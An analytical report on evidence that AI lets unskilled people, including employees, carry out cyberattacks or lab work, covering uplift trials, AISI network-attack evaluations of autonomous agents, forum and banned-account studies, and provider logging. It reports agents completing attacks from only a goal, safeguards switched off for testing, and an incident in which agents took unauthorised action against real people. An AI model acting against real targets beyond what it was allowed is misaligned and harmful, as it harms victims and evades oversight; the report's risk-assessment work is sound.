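There seems to be no published hands-on trial with 2026 models. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described such trials as future work. They expect the trials could show more uplift, because newer models no longer make several of the mistakes that held novices back in 2025. So far they have tested only the models' advice, without novices acting on it. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published the same month, tests AI agents on 100 tasks with raw laboratory data, also without novices doing the lab work.

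New AI models come out much faster than laboratory trials can be prepared. Four people worked on the Active Site trial for over a year, and four leading models came out while it was running. The trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as some widely used biology tests for AI models. METR's author considers the need for skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money, and proposes a trial every six months.

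After seeing the 2025 results, Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected that 7% of the AI group would complete the core tasks if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. These forecasts may be too low, because they were made before Rodriguez and colleagues showed how often wrong advice had contributed to failure. If the forecasts are right, another trial of the same size would probably be too small to detect the change. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 6.6% and 11%, researchers would need roughly 650 people in each group.

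## From helping a novice to doing the work: the cyberattack trials

In the biology trials, a person had to carry out the AI's suggestions by hand. But a cyberattack consists mostly of commands, which a coding agent can run itself, so a novice attacker may not need to learn much.

An AI system can assist a person by supplying information, advice or code, or the person can set a goal and delegate the whole task to it. Suppose the warehouse clerk, who has no permission to delete the stock records, asks a chatbot for help deleting them. The clerk has to understand the answer, fit it to the company's system, notice when something goes wrong and describe the problem well enough to get better advice, so the clerk's skill limits the result even when the advice is good. If an agent does all of this instead, the clerk's skill may hardly matter, and the agent's ability becomes the limit.

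An unskilled person can even make an AI system perform worse. In the biology study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with AI often scored lower than the AI models did alone.

Delegation is a matter of degree. If an agent completes nine steps and gets stuck on the tenth, the person has to do the tenth, which may well be the hardest. An expert could finish the job, but a novice would probably still fail. One criterion for "Critical", the top level of cyber risk in OpenAI's safety framework, describes nearly complete delegation, in which a model can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target "given only a high level desired goal".

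### RAND's trial of people with chatbots

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute) commissioned RAND to measure how much AI helps less skilled people attack computer systems. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of 157 people that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Half could use leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as chatbots, and half worked without AI. Some participants were novices and others were "technical", including people with some background in cybersecurity. They had eight hours for three practice attacks, each with a chain of questions that took them through the attack from start to finish.

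On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. Most of the estimated gains were not statistically significant.

The 18-point gain is very uncertain. If, say, half of the participants were novices and 20% of those without AI finished, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −2 to +38 points. The difference in gains between novices and technical participants would be even more uncertain. Technical participants may also have gained less because more of them could finish the easiest attack without help.

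The failures on the harder attacks are firmer evidence. However much the chatbots of August 2025 helped, novices still failed to complete these attacks, as did most people who knew something about security.

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because AI seems to have given people some basic skills, or the motivation to keep going, without making them better at every later step. This early help could matter more outside a trial, where nobody expects a beginner to stay for eight hours.

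Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, but neither difference was statistically significant. These comparisons leave out everyone who failed, so random assignment no longer makes the groups comparable. If AI helped some weaker participants finish slowly when they would otherwise have failed, the figures would understate the time it saved.

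Half of the people with AI had a model refuse to answer at least once, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. That is a fifth of the AI group, or about 16 people. The refusals slowed people down, and the gains might have been somewhat larger if the models had always answered. But refusals can't explain why nearly everyone failed the harder attacks, since the other half of the AI group never had a model refuse.

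### The same challenges with a coding agent

RAND published the trial on 28 May 2026. Four weeks later, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, reported that Claude Code had solved every challenge. Each took less than an hour, and usage fees for the whole set totaled less than $20. The researchers used two models already available to the public, gave simple instructions with no real security knowledge, and stepped in only when a process hung.

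Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out such attacks. They inferred this from trials in which the researchers operated the agent themselves, without recruiting another group of novices. The inference is plausible because their instructions required so little expertise, but a novice would still have to know what to ask for and recognise that a process has hung. Installing the agent may also put some people off, though Sperisen and colleagues expect this barrier to fall quickly because a chatbot can help with it. An employer that installs a coding agent on everyone's computer removes that barrier.

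There is little direct evidence on novices using agents to carry out attacks. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026) followed an undergraduate with no hacking experience who used an agent on practice challenges, but a success rate can't be estimated from one student. In Anthropic's data on ordinary work with Claude Code, only 15% of novices' sessions met the standard for success. A practice attack is probably easier to delegate than most office work, because the goal is precise and the agent can check whether it has succeeded.

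One of the retest's results was also less independent than it looks. The model used progress that a different model had already made on the same target, so its time and cost understate what a fresh attack would have taken. Sperisen and colleagues take this as a warning that real companies may make the next attack easier if they only partly clean up after an intruder.

### Why the first result expired so quickly

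Between the two studies, the models improved and the way of using them changed. Participants in the trial had to carry out a chatbot's advice themselves, while in the retest Claude Code ran commands, read the errors and tried again. RAND changed both at once, so the retest can't show how much each contributed.

Some of the gain probably came from using an agent rather than a chatbot. In *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, the security firms Wiz Research and Irregular tested agents based on 2025 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which RAND's participants had used as chatbots. The agents were highly proficient when the testers directed them to a specific task, but did less well in more realistic tests with less direction. The challenges differed from RAND's, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the 2025 models could do more by themselves than RAND's participants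 managed to do with them.

Another before-and-after comparison had less dramatic results. The security company Forescout tested whether someone with limited experience could use AI chatbots to find and exploit software flaws, and later repeated the test with agents. According to Black Hat MEA's *Have AI agents moved from assistants to autonomous hackers?*, some public models could now do this without elaborate instructions. But false positives were still common, and only a few models coped well with the harder tasks.

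Moderate improvement at each step of an attack can sharply raise the chance that the whole attack succeeds. An attack with ten steps, each with a 70% chance of success, works about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰). At 95% per step, it works about 60% of the time. A trial that counts only completed attacks may therefore show almost no success shortly before success becomes common.

AISI tracks the length, in human working time, of the cyber tasks that leading models complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and the next models improved faster still, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports. RAND's trial began almost nine months before RAND published the results. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the tasks that models could complete would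 have become nearly four times as long over those nine months.

Better models alone would make such a trial somewhat out of date. Delegating the work to the model is a bigger problem, because the trial measures how well people can follow advice, and that no longer decides whether the attack works. The trial is still a reasonable guide to what employees could do with a 2025 chatbot.

### Practice targets don't fight back

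The systems in RAND's challenges had known kinds of weakness and nobody defending them. A real company may notice an intruder, lock the account and repair the flaw during the attack. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), a study that had agents attack and defend at the same time, points out that most tests don't measure defence. Sperisen and colleagues also think future tests need defenders who can detect and counter an attack, though such tests cost much more and their results depend on the defenders' skill.

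Participants in a trial don't risk arrest, and fear of prison could stop many people who would willingly attack a practice system. A real attacker also has to choose a victim, avoid identification and perhaps turn stolen data into money. A novice who delegates the attack to an AI agent may not know what evidence the agent leaves behind, and if the agent runs on an AI company's servers, the company may have a record of the request.

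But real attackers also have advantages over trial participants. They have more than eight hours, and they can usually switch targets when one proves too difficult. If an attack has a 1% chance of working on any one company, and the results are independent, someone who tries it on 200 companies has an 87% chance of getting into at least one. Cheap agents make that many attempts affordable, though this helps the warehouse clerk less, because the clerk cares about only one company.

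### AISI's test networks

AISI tests whether models can attack whole simulated company networks without human help. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes tests on a network called The Last Ones, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the two models RAND used in its retest, completed an average of 16 steps. The ability to solve RAND's challenges therefore did not mean a model could take over even a small, weakly defended network.

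By May, AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second network, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. In all these attacks, the model started with access to the network. The networks had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

The institute then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. Its designers followed many standard defensive practices and, unlike in the earlier tests, did not plant a weak route for the models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run.

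| Model | Runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the network to resist attack for much longer, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Twelve successes in twelve attempts are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 74%, but even that would be high for an attack nobody had planned in advance.

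The AISI results are strong evidence that people can delegate an attack to a model, because the models received only an objective. Zorz (2026) notes in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. For a novice who can simply give the model an objective, how well it performs without human help may matter more.

Several features made the network easier to attack than a well-run company's. It was small, lacked some recent security updates, and had automated protection but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. A configuration mistake also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, although they had no login credentials. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) compares their position to that of an attacker who already has a foothold. An employee has one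 too, so the mistake makes the test less like an attack by a stranger and perhaps more like one by the warehouse clerk. An agent that can gain control of a network might give the clerk the permission that AI seemed unable to supply earlier in this report.

Other conditions may have made the test harder than a real attack. The network had no cloud services, careless users or forgotten old machines, any of which can give an attacker a way in. AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling" and thinks larger budgets or human guidance could improve it.

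Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside test, concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not manage to attack fully hardened ones. The model scored 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 52% on evading detection, up from 51%. The same model solved AISI's network every time, so that network evidently fell short of what Irregular means by "fully hardened". If evasion is improving more slowly than exploitation, companies that watch their networks closely may be much safer than the Zero Energy result suggests.

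#### Would an ordinary user get the same result?

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so an employee using the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra probably wouldn't get the same help. OpenAI released that version with tighter restrictions and reserves a more permissive one for approved security users. But RAND's retest used publicly available models, which solved every exercise. The safeguards may still have worked as intended. Security students legitimately do similar exercises, so an AI company has good reason to allow them.

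Open-weight models weaken the protection that restrictions provide. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that they trail the best closed models by four to seven months, and found that safeguards barely hindered its tests. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 on short cyber tasks at less than half the cost. By the time RAND published its retest, a model that anyone could download could therefore probably solve challenges like RAND's. GLM-5.2 did worse than Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones.

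If the same lag applied to GPT-6.2 Astra, an open-weight model of similar ability would appear between about March and June 2027. AISI warns that its comparison can't predict whether open-weight models will match the larger jumps that closed models have made since April 2026.

AISI's *Incident Report* provides some evidence that agents will act against real targets. During a routine test in July 2026, agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. But this was an accident, so it can't show how often a deliberate attack would succeed. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, none of which exploited new kinds of weakness (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

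Defenders can also delegate work to AI models. When AISI had several models examine a copy of its own computer systems, every model found problems worth fixing. Whether this cancels out the attackers' gain depends largely on who acts first, so a company that takes months to install a security update benefits little from finding the flaw early.

### Could delegation remove the hands-on barrier?

In physical work, delegation would require a robot or another person to carry out the AI system's decisions. In the Active Site trial, the novices had to do the physical work themselves, and Hong and colleagues found no significant benefit from AI in completing the core tasks. There seems to be no published trial in which novices handed an entire laboratory project to an AI system, so the evidence is indirect.

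The desk-based part of biology already looks suited to delegation, because a model can answer questions and do computing tasks without physical work. A reliable model could have chosen the DNA pieces for the Active Site participants, but the participants would still have had to assemble the pieces by hand, and many people with a workable approach failed at that stage.

A robot could help with the handling but would not give an agent the quick feedback that makes coding agents effective. An agent that needs one minute to try a command and read the result can make 480 attempts in eight hours. If each attempt takes three days because something has to grow, an agent working on one at a time can make about 18 in eight weeks. Running many experiments at once would help if the agent knew which ones to run, but the agents in the *LabBench* tests rarely chose the right next experiment.

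Someone who pays a laboratory to do the work doesn't need hands-on skill, because the laboratory's staff have it. People with enough money could do this before AI existed, but they had to know what to order. An AI system could specify the order and answer the laboratory's questions. The laboratory could still refuse, so its checks on customers might become the main obstacle.

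## Who appears in real AI-assisted attacks

RAND's retest suggests that a beginner could hand a practice attack to a coding agent, but it doesn't show who is attacking real companies. More attacks could mean that AI has drawn in new people or that existing offenders are working faster. If 1,000 offenders each carry out ten attacks a year, the total would double to 20,000 if another 1,000 people joined them at the same rate, or if the original 1,000 carried out twenty each. Victims couldn't tell which had happened, but an employer would want to know because the newcomers might come from its own staff.

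Teenagers were renting attacks long before chatbots existed, so some of the beginners who now use AI would have attacked somebody anyway. Counting these beginners therefore doesn't settle whether AI changes who can carry out an attack.

### What offenders tell each other

In March 2026, Hughes and colleagues, from the universities of Cambridge, Edinburgh and Strathclyde, published a study of how people on cybercrime forums discuss AI. They searched more than 100 million posts for words connected with AI and found 97,895 threads begun between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 10 December 2025. Two researchers analysed about 3,200 of these threads closely, and one of them read more than 20,000 further discussions.

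AI mainly helped people who could already program. They used it to look up errors and write routine code, much as they had used search engines and cheat sheets before, and most of their success stories came from ordinary jobs or hobbies. Less skilled members got little out of vibe coding and kept using other people's scripts. One member explained in 2024 that people who don't know the basics can't tell which part of the code is broken and will struggle even to ask the chatbot to fix it. When another member posted instructions for using AI to disguise malware, a reader joked that a security analyst could finish analyzing the result in an hour.

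Hughes and colleagues also looked at "Dark AI", chatbots that sellers advertise to criminals as having no restrictions. They found no significant evidence that beginners had succeeded with these products. Members mostly asked for free access or enjoyed getting the chatbot to talk about forbidden subjects. The apparent developers of one well-known product eventually admitted that it was just a chatbot with its restrictions removed, and that anyone could get the same results elsewhere.

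A lack of technical skill was probably not the main thing holding most of these people back. They want to make money, and they can buy or download the software they need. Running the business is harder, because they have to find customers, collect payments and keep platforms from closing their accounts. Ready-made scripts had already removed most of the need to write code before chatbots could write it. Many beginners also join forums to be around other people, and would rather learn from them than from a machine.

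AI made more difference to high-volume schemes that earn little each time, such as filling websites with generated text to collect advertising money. The people running these schemes had been automating them for years. Even they had mixed results, and some romance scammers complained that their potential victims were now talking to chatbots instead.

Harassment is an exception. In 2023 one forum member offered to turn a photograph of any woman into a fake nude image for a dollar. Buyers needed no skill, so AI probably did enable new people to do harm, although they bought a service rather than building anything. Hughes and colleagues consider AI-assisted harassment a more urgent problem than AI's effect on traditional cybercrime.

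Before looking at the evidence, they described two ways AI might change cybercrime. In the extreme one, a single person could buy an automated system that did the work of a whole gang. In the milder one, coding assistants would bring in more beginners without changing how the business works. They concluded that even the milder version might overstate what had happened by the end of 2025.

#### How much silence proves

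This conclusion depends heavily on what people did not post. Hughes and colleagues argue that if AI had given beginners real power, somebody would be selling guides and tools, as happened with earlier methods. That is reasonable for communities where showing off a working method earns money and status, but people with a very profitable method may keep it to themselves. The study also covers only forums that anyone can join. Serious groups talk in private, and some of the communities may have moved to messaging apps.

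The forums are even less likely to include someone like the warehouse clerk, who wants to wipe one company's stock records. He has nothing to sell and no reason to join a community of fraudsters. If AI mostly helps with unusual attacks on individual workplaces, a study of forums could miss nearly all of them.

Hughes and colleagues picked 600 threads by random sampling, half of them spread across topics, and used an AI model to find about 2,600 that seemed to concern vibe coding. The threads the model chose were longer and more detailed, but the researchers found that on their own these gave a "wholly misleading" picture of what members were doing. Anyone who read only those threads would have thought the forums were full of people building things with AI, when the model had classed 97.3% of threads as being about something else.

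The study also found that, from the middle of 2025, members worried increasingly about losing programming jobs to AI. Hughes and colleagues think mass layoffs may disrupt cybercrime more than the tools do, by pushing skilled developers into fraud. A policy aimed at novices would overlook these new offenders because they already know how to program.

The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* gives "don't panic yet" as one of the researchers' messages to industry. They worry more about businesses and ordinary people adopting badly protected AI systems, which criminals could attack with little effort or skill. On this view, employees who build unsafe applications may help unskilled attackers more than a chatbot does, because an application that shows its data to every visitor needs no hacking. This was still mostly a prediction, since the forums contained only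 minor discussion of easily exploited vibe-coded websites.

### The accounts Anthropic banned

Evidence from an AI company looks more worrying. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and scored each account's risk from 0 to 100. The share of accounts scoring medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of that year to 56.1% in the second.

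Chance can't explain a rise of 22.6 percentage points. If each half of the year contributed 416 accounts, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 16 to 29 points. But the share of risky accounts can rise without any increase in the number of dangerous people. Suppose investigators examine 100 risky accounts and 200 less risky ones. If they later skip half of the less risky ones, the risky share rises from 33% to 50% even though nobody's behaviour has changed. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the increase.

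Requests for help building attack tools fell by 12%, while two kinds of request that imply the person is already inside somebody's network rose by 6% and 9%. Guru and colleagues report that some of the people making these last two kinds of request had low or moderate skill. The changes are modest, and preparing for attacks remained far more common. Of the 832 accounts, 560 used AI to develop malicious software, and only 54 used it to move from one part of a network to another.

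#### Does skill still matter?

Technical skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of the risk score (r = 0.28, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). Guru and colleagues removed skill from the score before making the comparison, to avoid partly comparing skill with itself. More skilled people tended to score higher on the other components, but differences in skill could account for only about 8% of the variation in them (r² = 0.08).

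Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that skilled and unskilled people also used a similar number of techniques, with the least skilled averaging about 16 and the most skilled about 20. The company takes this as a sign that AI now does advanced work for people who could not have done it themselves.

That is plausible, but at least three other things could weaken the correlation. One part of the score measures how much the AI model contributed, and a model may well contribute more when its user can do less. That would raise unskilled people's scores even if their attacks achieved little.

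Skill is also hard to judge from a conversation in which the AI does most of the work. An expert and a beginner who give the same short instruction may look alike, and such mistakes usually make a correlation look weaker than it is.

The selection of accounts could have a similar effect. Perhaps investigators tend to examine an account in detail if its owner is very skilled or asks for something alarming. Nearly all the unskilled people in the data would then be there because of alarming requests, so they would look riskier than unskilled users in general.

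#### Why the score adds instead of multiplying

Guru and colleagues calculate the risk score by adding three factors: how threatening the person seems, how much the AI model contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. This is a deliberate departure from traditional estimates of cyber risk, which multiply their factors because an attack fails if any one of them is missing.

Adding the scores gives a very different result from multiplying them for the curious employee who accidentally built an index of everyone's medical notes. Suppose this employee gets 0 out of 10 for threat, 9 for the AI's contribution and 6 for potential harm. The sum is 15 out of 30, or 50 on a scale of 100, but the product is zero. These scores are invented and the real weights may differ, but Guru and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an inexperienced person experimenting with a coding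 agent accidentally produces working attack software. They want their system to detect this case despite the lack of intent.

They also want the scoring to identify a person who has built malicious software but, as far as anyone knows, hasn't used it yet. Multiplication would give that person a score of zero because there is no victim, and that score would be useless to a company trying to stop an attack before it happens.

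Adding the scores can give the same total to people with very different chances of causing harm. If the warehouse clerk scored 6 for threat, 5 for the AI's contribution and 4 for potential harm, the total would again be 15 out of 30. Multiplying would give the clerk 120 out of 1,000 and the curious employee zero. Guru and colleagues say that their scores measure how concerning a case is and do not predict whether an attack will succeed. An estimate of how many people will cause deliberate harm therefore can't use the rise from 33.5% to 56.1% as the probability of success.

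The scores could also rise because a better model gave the same people more useful answers to the same requests. That would be a real increase in risk, but not evidence that a different kind of person had started attacking companies.

#### The highest score

The account with the maximum score of 100 belonged to a state-sponsored espionage operation, which Anthropic disrupted in November 2025. It used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts each used. It differed from them in the software its operators had built around Claude Code, which let the agent carry out most stages of an attack and choose its own next steps.

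So the most dangerous user in the data had little in common with a payroll clerk. Hughes and colleagues note that striking examples of AI-assisted hacking have almost always involved states or state-linked groups, and cite a rebuttal suggesting that these operations often failed. Guru and colleagues expect the surrounding software to matter more as the techniques become common. Building that software currently takes skill, but less may be needed if people can download it ready-made, as they did with earlier attack kits.

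### How both studies can be right

Hughes and colleagues found that few offenders gained much from AI, while Anthropic's staff found people using it for increasingly serious work. The two teams studied different people.

| | Hughes and colleagues | Guru and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People covered | Members of open cybercrime forums | People whose misuse of Claude Anthropic detected |
| Period | November 2022 to 10 December 2025 | March 2025 to March 2026 |
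| Evidence | What they told each other | What they asked the AI to do |
| Likely to miss | People who keep their methods private | People who use no AI, or another company's |

A beginner who downloads a ready-made script and never opens a chatbot may appear on a forum but can't be among Anthropic's banned accounts. Suppose 100 of 10,000 offenders use Claude. If the number doing something serious with it rises from 33 to 56, Anthropic will see a steep increase. But the share of all offenders doing so rises only from 0.33% to 0.56%, which someone reading a few thousand forum threads could easily miss.

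The dates also explain part of the disagreement. The studies overlap for about nine months, but the forum data end three months before Anthropic's and go back to a time when most people had only chatbots. The member who complained in 2024 about not knowing which part of the code had broken had a problem that coding agents have since reduced. About 80% of the banned accounts had misused Claude Code, whereas Hughes and colleagues saw almost no discussion of using agents to run a criminal business. Their finding is therefore a better guide to chatbots than to agents.

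Both groups may also see what they expect. Hughes and colleagues warn that security companies have an incentive to present small experiments as a major threat, and an AI company may gain from showing that its products are powerful and that it polices them well. Nobody outside Anthropic can easily check how it chose and scored the accounts. The university researchers have no product to sell, but they openly scorn AI hype, and a different reader might have found more promise in the same threads.

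Neither study can show how many of its subjects are new to crime. Anthropic knows what users requested from each account, but account records don't show a user's whole past, and one person may open several accounts. Forum members can pose as beginners or experts. To distinguish new offenders from existing ones who now work faster, researchers would need to follow the same people from before they used AI and compare them with similar people who never used it.

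### The rise in autumn 2026

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has more recent information than either study, and most of it suggests that existing attackers are working faster. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, the NCSC considers AI unlikely to change hostile actors' goals but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

The agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, made a similar point when he launched the review on 3 November, warning that attackers could now find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a once unimaginable scale (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Software companies were already repairing far more flaws than before, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks exploiting such flaws.

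Three weeks later the NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The two statements can both be true. The annual review covers the year to 31 August, just before the rise began. Also, when attackers switch to AI, AI-assisted attacks increase even if the total number of attacks stays the same.

In the November post, which Martin quotes, the NCSC blames software that lets AI agents carry out attacks. Security testers built it to check their own defences, and attackers combine it with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. The agents search more thoroughly than a person would, learn immediately from their failures and cost little to run. They also produce conspicuous activity, so a company that monitors its network should be able to detect them. The NCSC thinks ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen, but warns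 that later versions may be less conspicuous.

The post says that the tools offer "no new capability the typical threat actor would have access to", but also contribute to "an uplift in capability". These statements are compatible if uplift includes doing the same thing faster and more cheaply. But both concern the typical attacker, who already knows how to break into things, so the tools could still give an office worker new abilities.

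The users of this software are only partly known. Martin reports that the FBI has warned of criminals and state-sponsored groups using the most prominent example. Neither description rules out beginners. But when the NCSC's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, discussed finding new flaws with AI, he referred to its use "by sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals", according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*.

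The NCSC's evidence has its own bias, because it depends on organisations noticing and reporting attacks. Noisy attacks are easier to notice, so if beginners keep their agents' default settings while experts make their agents quieter, the reports would overrepresent beginners.

### Three alleged beginners

News coverage of individual cases can be misleading about offenders' backgrounds, even though police and reporters can ask what a suspect did before. In a South Korean case from October 2026, some headlines said that the alleged ringleader had no IT background, but he had reportedly worked at a security company.

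Whether he counts as a novice depends on the definition. RAND assigned people with some cybersecurity background to its trial's technical group, so he might not have qualified as a novice there. Zapier asked survey respondents whether they had studied programming or worked as a developer, and somebody could work at a security company without doing either. His job doesn't prove that he could break into a network, since security companies also employ accountants and salespeople, but it does make "no IT background" a poor description of him.

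Police attributed about 60 of some 90 intrusions to a period of AI use that reports put at 44 days. That is about 1.4 intrusions a day. The size of the increase depends on how long the other 30 took. If they took T days, the rate during the period of AI use was (60 / 44) ÷ (30 / T) = T / 22 times the earlier rate.

| Time taken by the other 30 intrusions | Intrusions per day | Increase during the AI period |
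|---|---|---|
| 44 days | 0.68 | 2-fold |
| Six months | 0.16 | 8-fold |
| One year | 0.08 | 17-fold |

The rate would have fallen only if the other 30 had taken less than 22 days. An increase seems likely, but its size is very uncertain, and AI may not have caused all of it. The suspects would have become more skilled with practice, and may have recruited help or moved on to easier targets. If many of the 60 victims used the same faulty software, the discovery of a single flaw could account for much of the total. Older intrusions may also be missing from the count because companies had deleted their records by the time the police asked for them.

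Cause and effect could even run the other way. Someone who decides to attack many more companies has a good reason to start using AI, and would probably have increased their attacks somewhat without it.

The 30 intrusions outside the AI period are more informative than the increase. If the allegations are true and all 30 came before that period, the accused could already break into companies without AI. The case would then be an example of existing offenders working faster, regardless of the ringleader's reported background. If some came afterwards, they might have learned from the AI how to continue without it.

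The suspect in a Japanese case from July 2026 was 15. Age alone doesn't show inexperience, because a 15-year-old may have been programming since primary school and have far more free time than a professional. Young suspects aren't new either, since booter services attracted teenagers as customers and sometimes as operators. The case would have to show what the suspect could do without AI to count as evidence that AI creates attackers.

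The third case is the amateur said to have breached 14 companies in June 2026. "Amateur" can mean somebody with little skill or somebody who doesn't do it for a living, and only the first meaning is relevant to whether AI replaces skill. The number of breaches is also hard to interpret without knowing how many companies the person tried. Breaching 14 companies in 28 attempts would suggest that the attacker or the AI had considerable ability, while 14 in 1,400 would be much weaker evidence of that.

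All three cases attracted attention partly because the person seemed an unlikely hacker. An experienced criminal who saves a few hours a week with a coding agent is less newsworthy. Beginners are probably also easier to catch, because they know less about hiding. Both effects would make beginners more common in the news than among attackers overall, so a handful of cases can show at most that an unskilled person can succeed with AI.

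Even if the 14 breaches came from the number of attempts rather than from skill, they would matter, because cheap agents make 1,400 attempts affordable. An amateur who got in that way would not have needed to become more skilled, and might never have been able to breach a single company without the agents.

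## What access at work adds to public access, and which workplace controls follow

Anyone can subscribe to a coding agent that solves practice attacks like RAND's, or download an open-weight model that no company monitors, so an employee who wants to attack an unrelated company doesn't need AI tools from work. Workplace access therefore adds only what the employee can do with a work account but not with a personal one.

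### The case that a company licence adds little

As an invented example, suppose 100 employees want to do serious damage, and each has a 1% chance of success without AI. A coding agent raises that chance to 3%, and 90 of the 100 already have one at home. The expected number of successes is then 2.8 (90 × 3% + 10 × 1%), and it rises to 3 if the employer gives everyone an agent. Without AI it would be 1, so AI adds 2 expected successes, and access at work accounts for only 0.2 of them.

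Many people use private AI tools for work. Fortune (2025) reported on an MIT study in which 40% of companies had bought an official AI subscription, while staff at over 90% of companies regularly used personal tools. Surveys that count employees rather than companies give lower and widely varying figures. Microsoft's *Rise in ‘Shadow AI’ tools raising security concerns for UK organisations* reports that 71% of British employees have used unapproved AI tools at work and 51% do so every week. Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* cites a survey that put the figure at 59% in the United States, and at 93% among executives and senior managers. Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training* reports on a survey of 6,000 employees for the computer maker Lenovo, which found that between a fifth and a third use AI outside the IT department's control.

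Verizon's *2026 DBIR*, an annual report on data breaches, uses monitoring data from company devices rather than a survey. It found that 45% of employees regularly used AI on those devices, and that 67% of AI users did so through non-company accounts. If the second figure also holds for regular users, about 30% of employees regularly used AI through non-company accounts on company devices (0.45 × 0.67), close to Lenovo's estimate.

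These figures mostly concern chatbots, so they don't show that 90 in 100 employees have a coding agent. The argument depends more on anyone being able to buy one. Somebody planning a serious attack would probably do so, but somebody with a passing grudge might use an agent only if it were already on their work computer.

Some employers also have models that the public can't buy. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists Claude Mythos 5.2 as available only to approved partners, while Claude Fable 5.2 is generally available. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes the partners for the previous version as working in areas such as cybersecurity and life sciences. A partner that opened such a model to its whole staff would give them access they couldn't get at home.

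Employer-paid AI use adds less to public access than it might seem. AISI's test attacks with GPT-6.2 Astra had a median cost of $168, which most people with a salary could afford. At that rate, attempts on 200 companies would cost $33,600. Few employees could pay that themselves. A large company's AI budget might cover it, but a bill that size under one employee's name should attract attention.

A work account also carries the employee's name, and the company can log what its AI agents do and discipline or dismiss anyone who misuses them. An employee who thought ahead would therefore plan an attack on outsiders away from work. For such attacks, access at work usually adds little to public access, except when the employee acts on impulse or the employer has models the public can't use.

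### What the AI provider can see

The provider may see less of a business customer's activity than of a private customer's. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of requests sent through its API, which connects a company's own software to the models, for up to 30 days to detect abuse. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives the same limit for ordinary API content. If Anthropic's classifiers (automated systems that look for rule-breaking) flag content, Anthropic can keep it for two years and the classifier scores for seven.

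Eligible companies can instead arrange zero data retention, so the provider doesn't normally keep requests or answers after processing them. Banks and hospitals have good reasons to want this. The classifiers still check each request, and Anthropic keeps their results. But if a request passed the check, nobody at the provider can read it later. In its terms, OpenAI makes customers with this arrangement responsible for ensuring that their users follow OpenAI's rules.

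A harmful project can look harmless one request at a time. The warehouse clerk might ask about the backup schedule on Monday and, on Thursday, ask for a program that deletes old files, and an administrator could have good reasons for both requests. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives this problem as the reason the company began keeping 30 days of data when it released Fable 5. The document also mentions criminals who stole business customers' login details, so a log may show whose account made a request but not who was using it.

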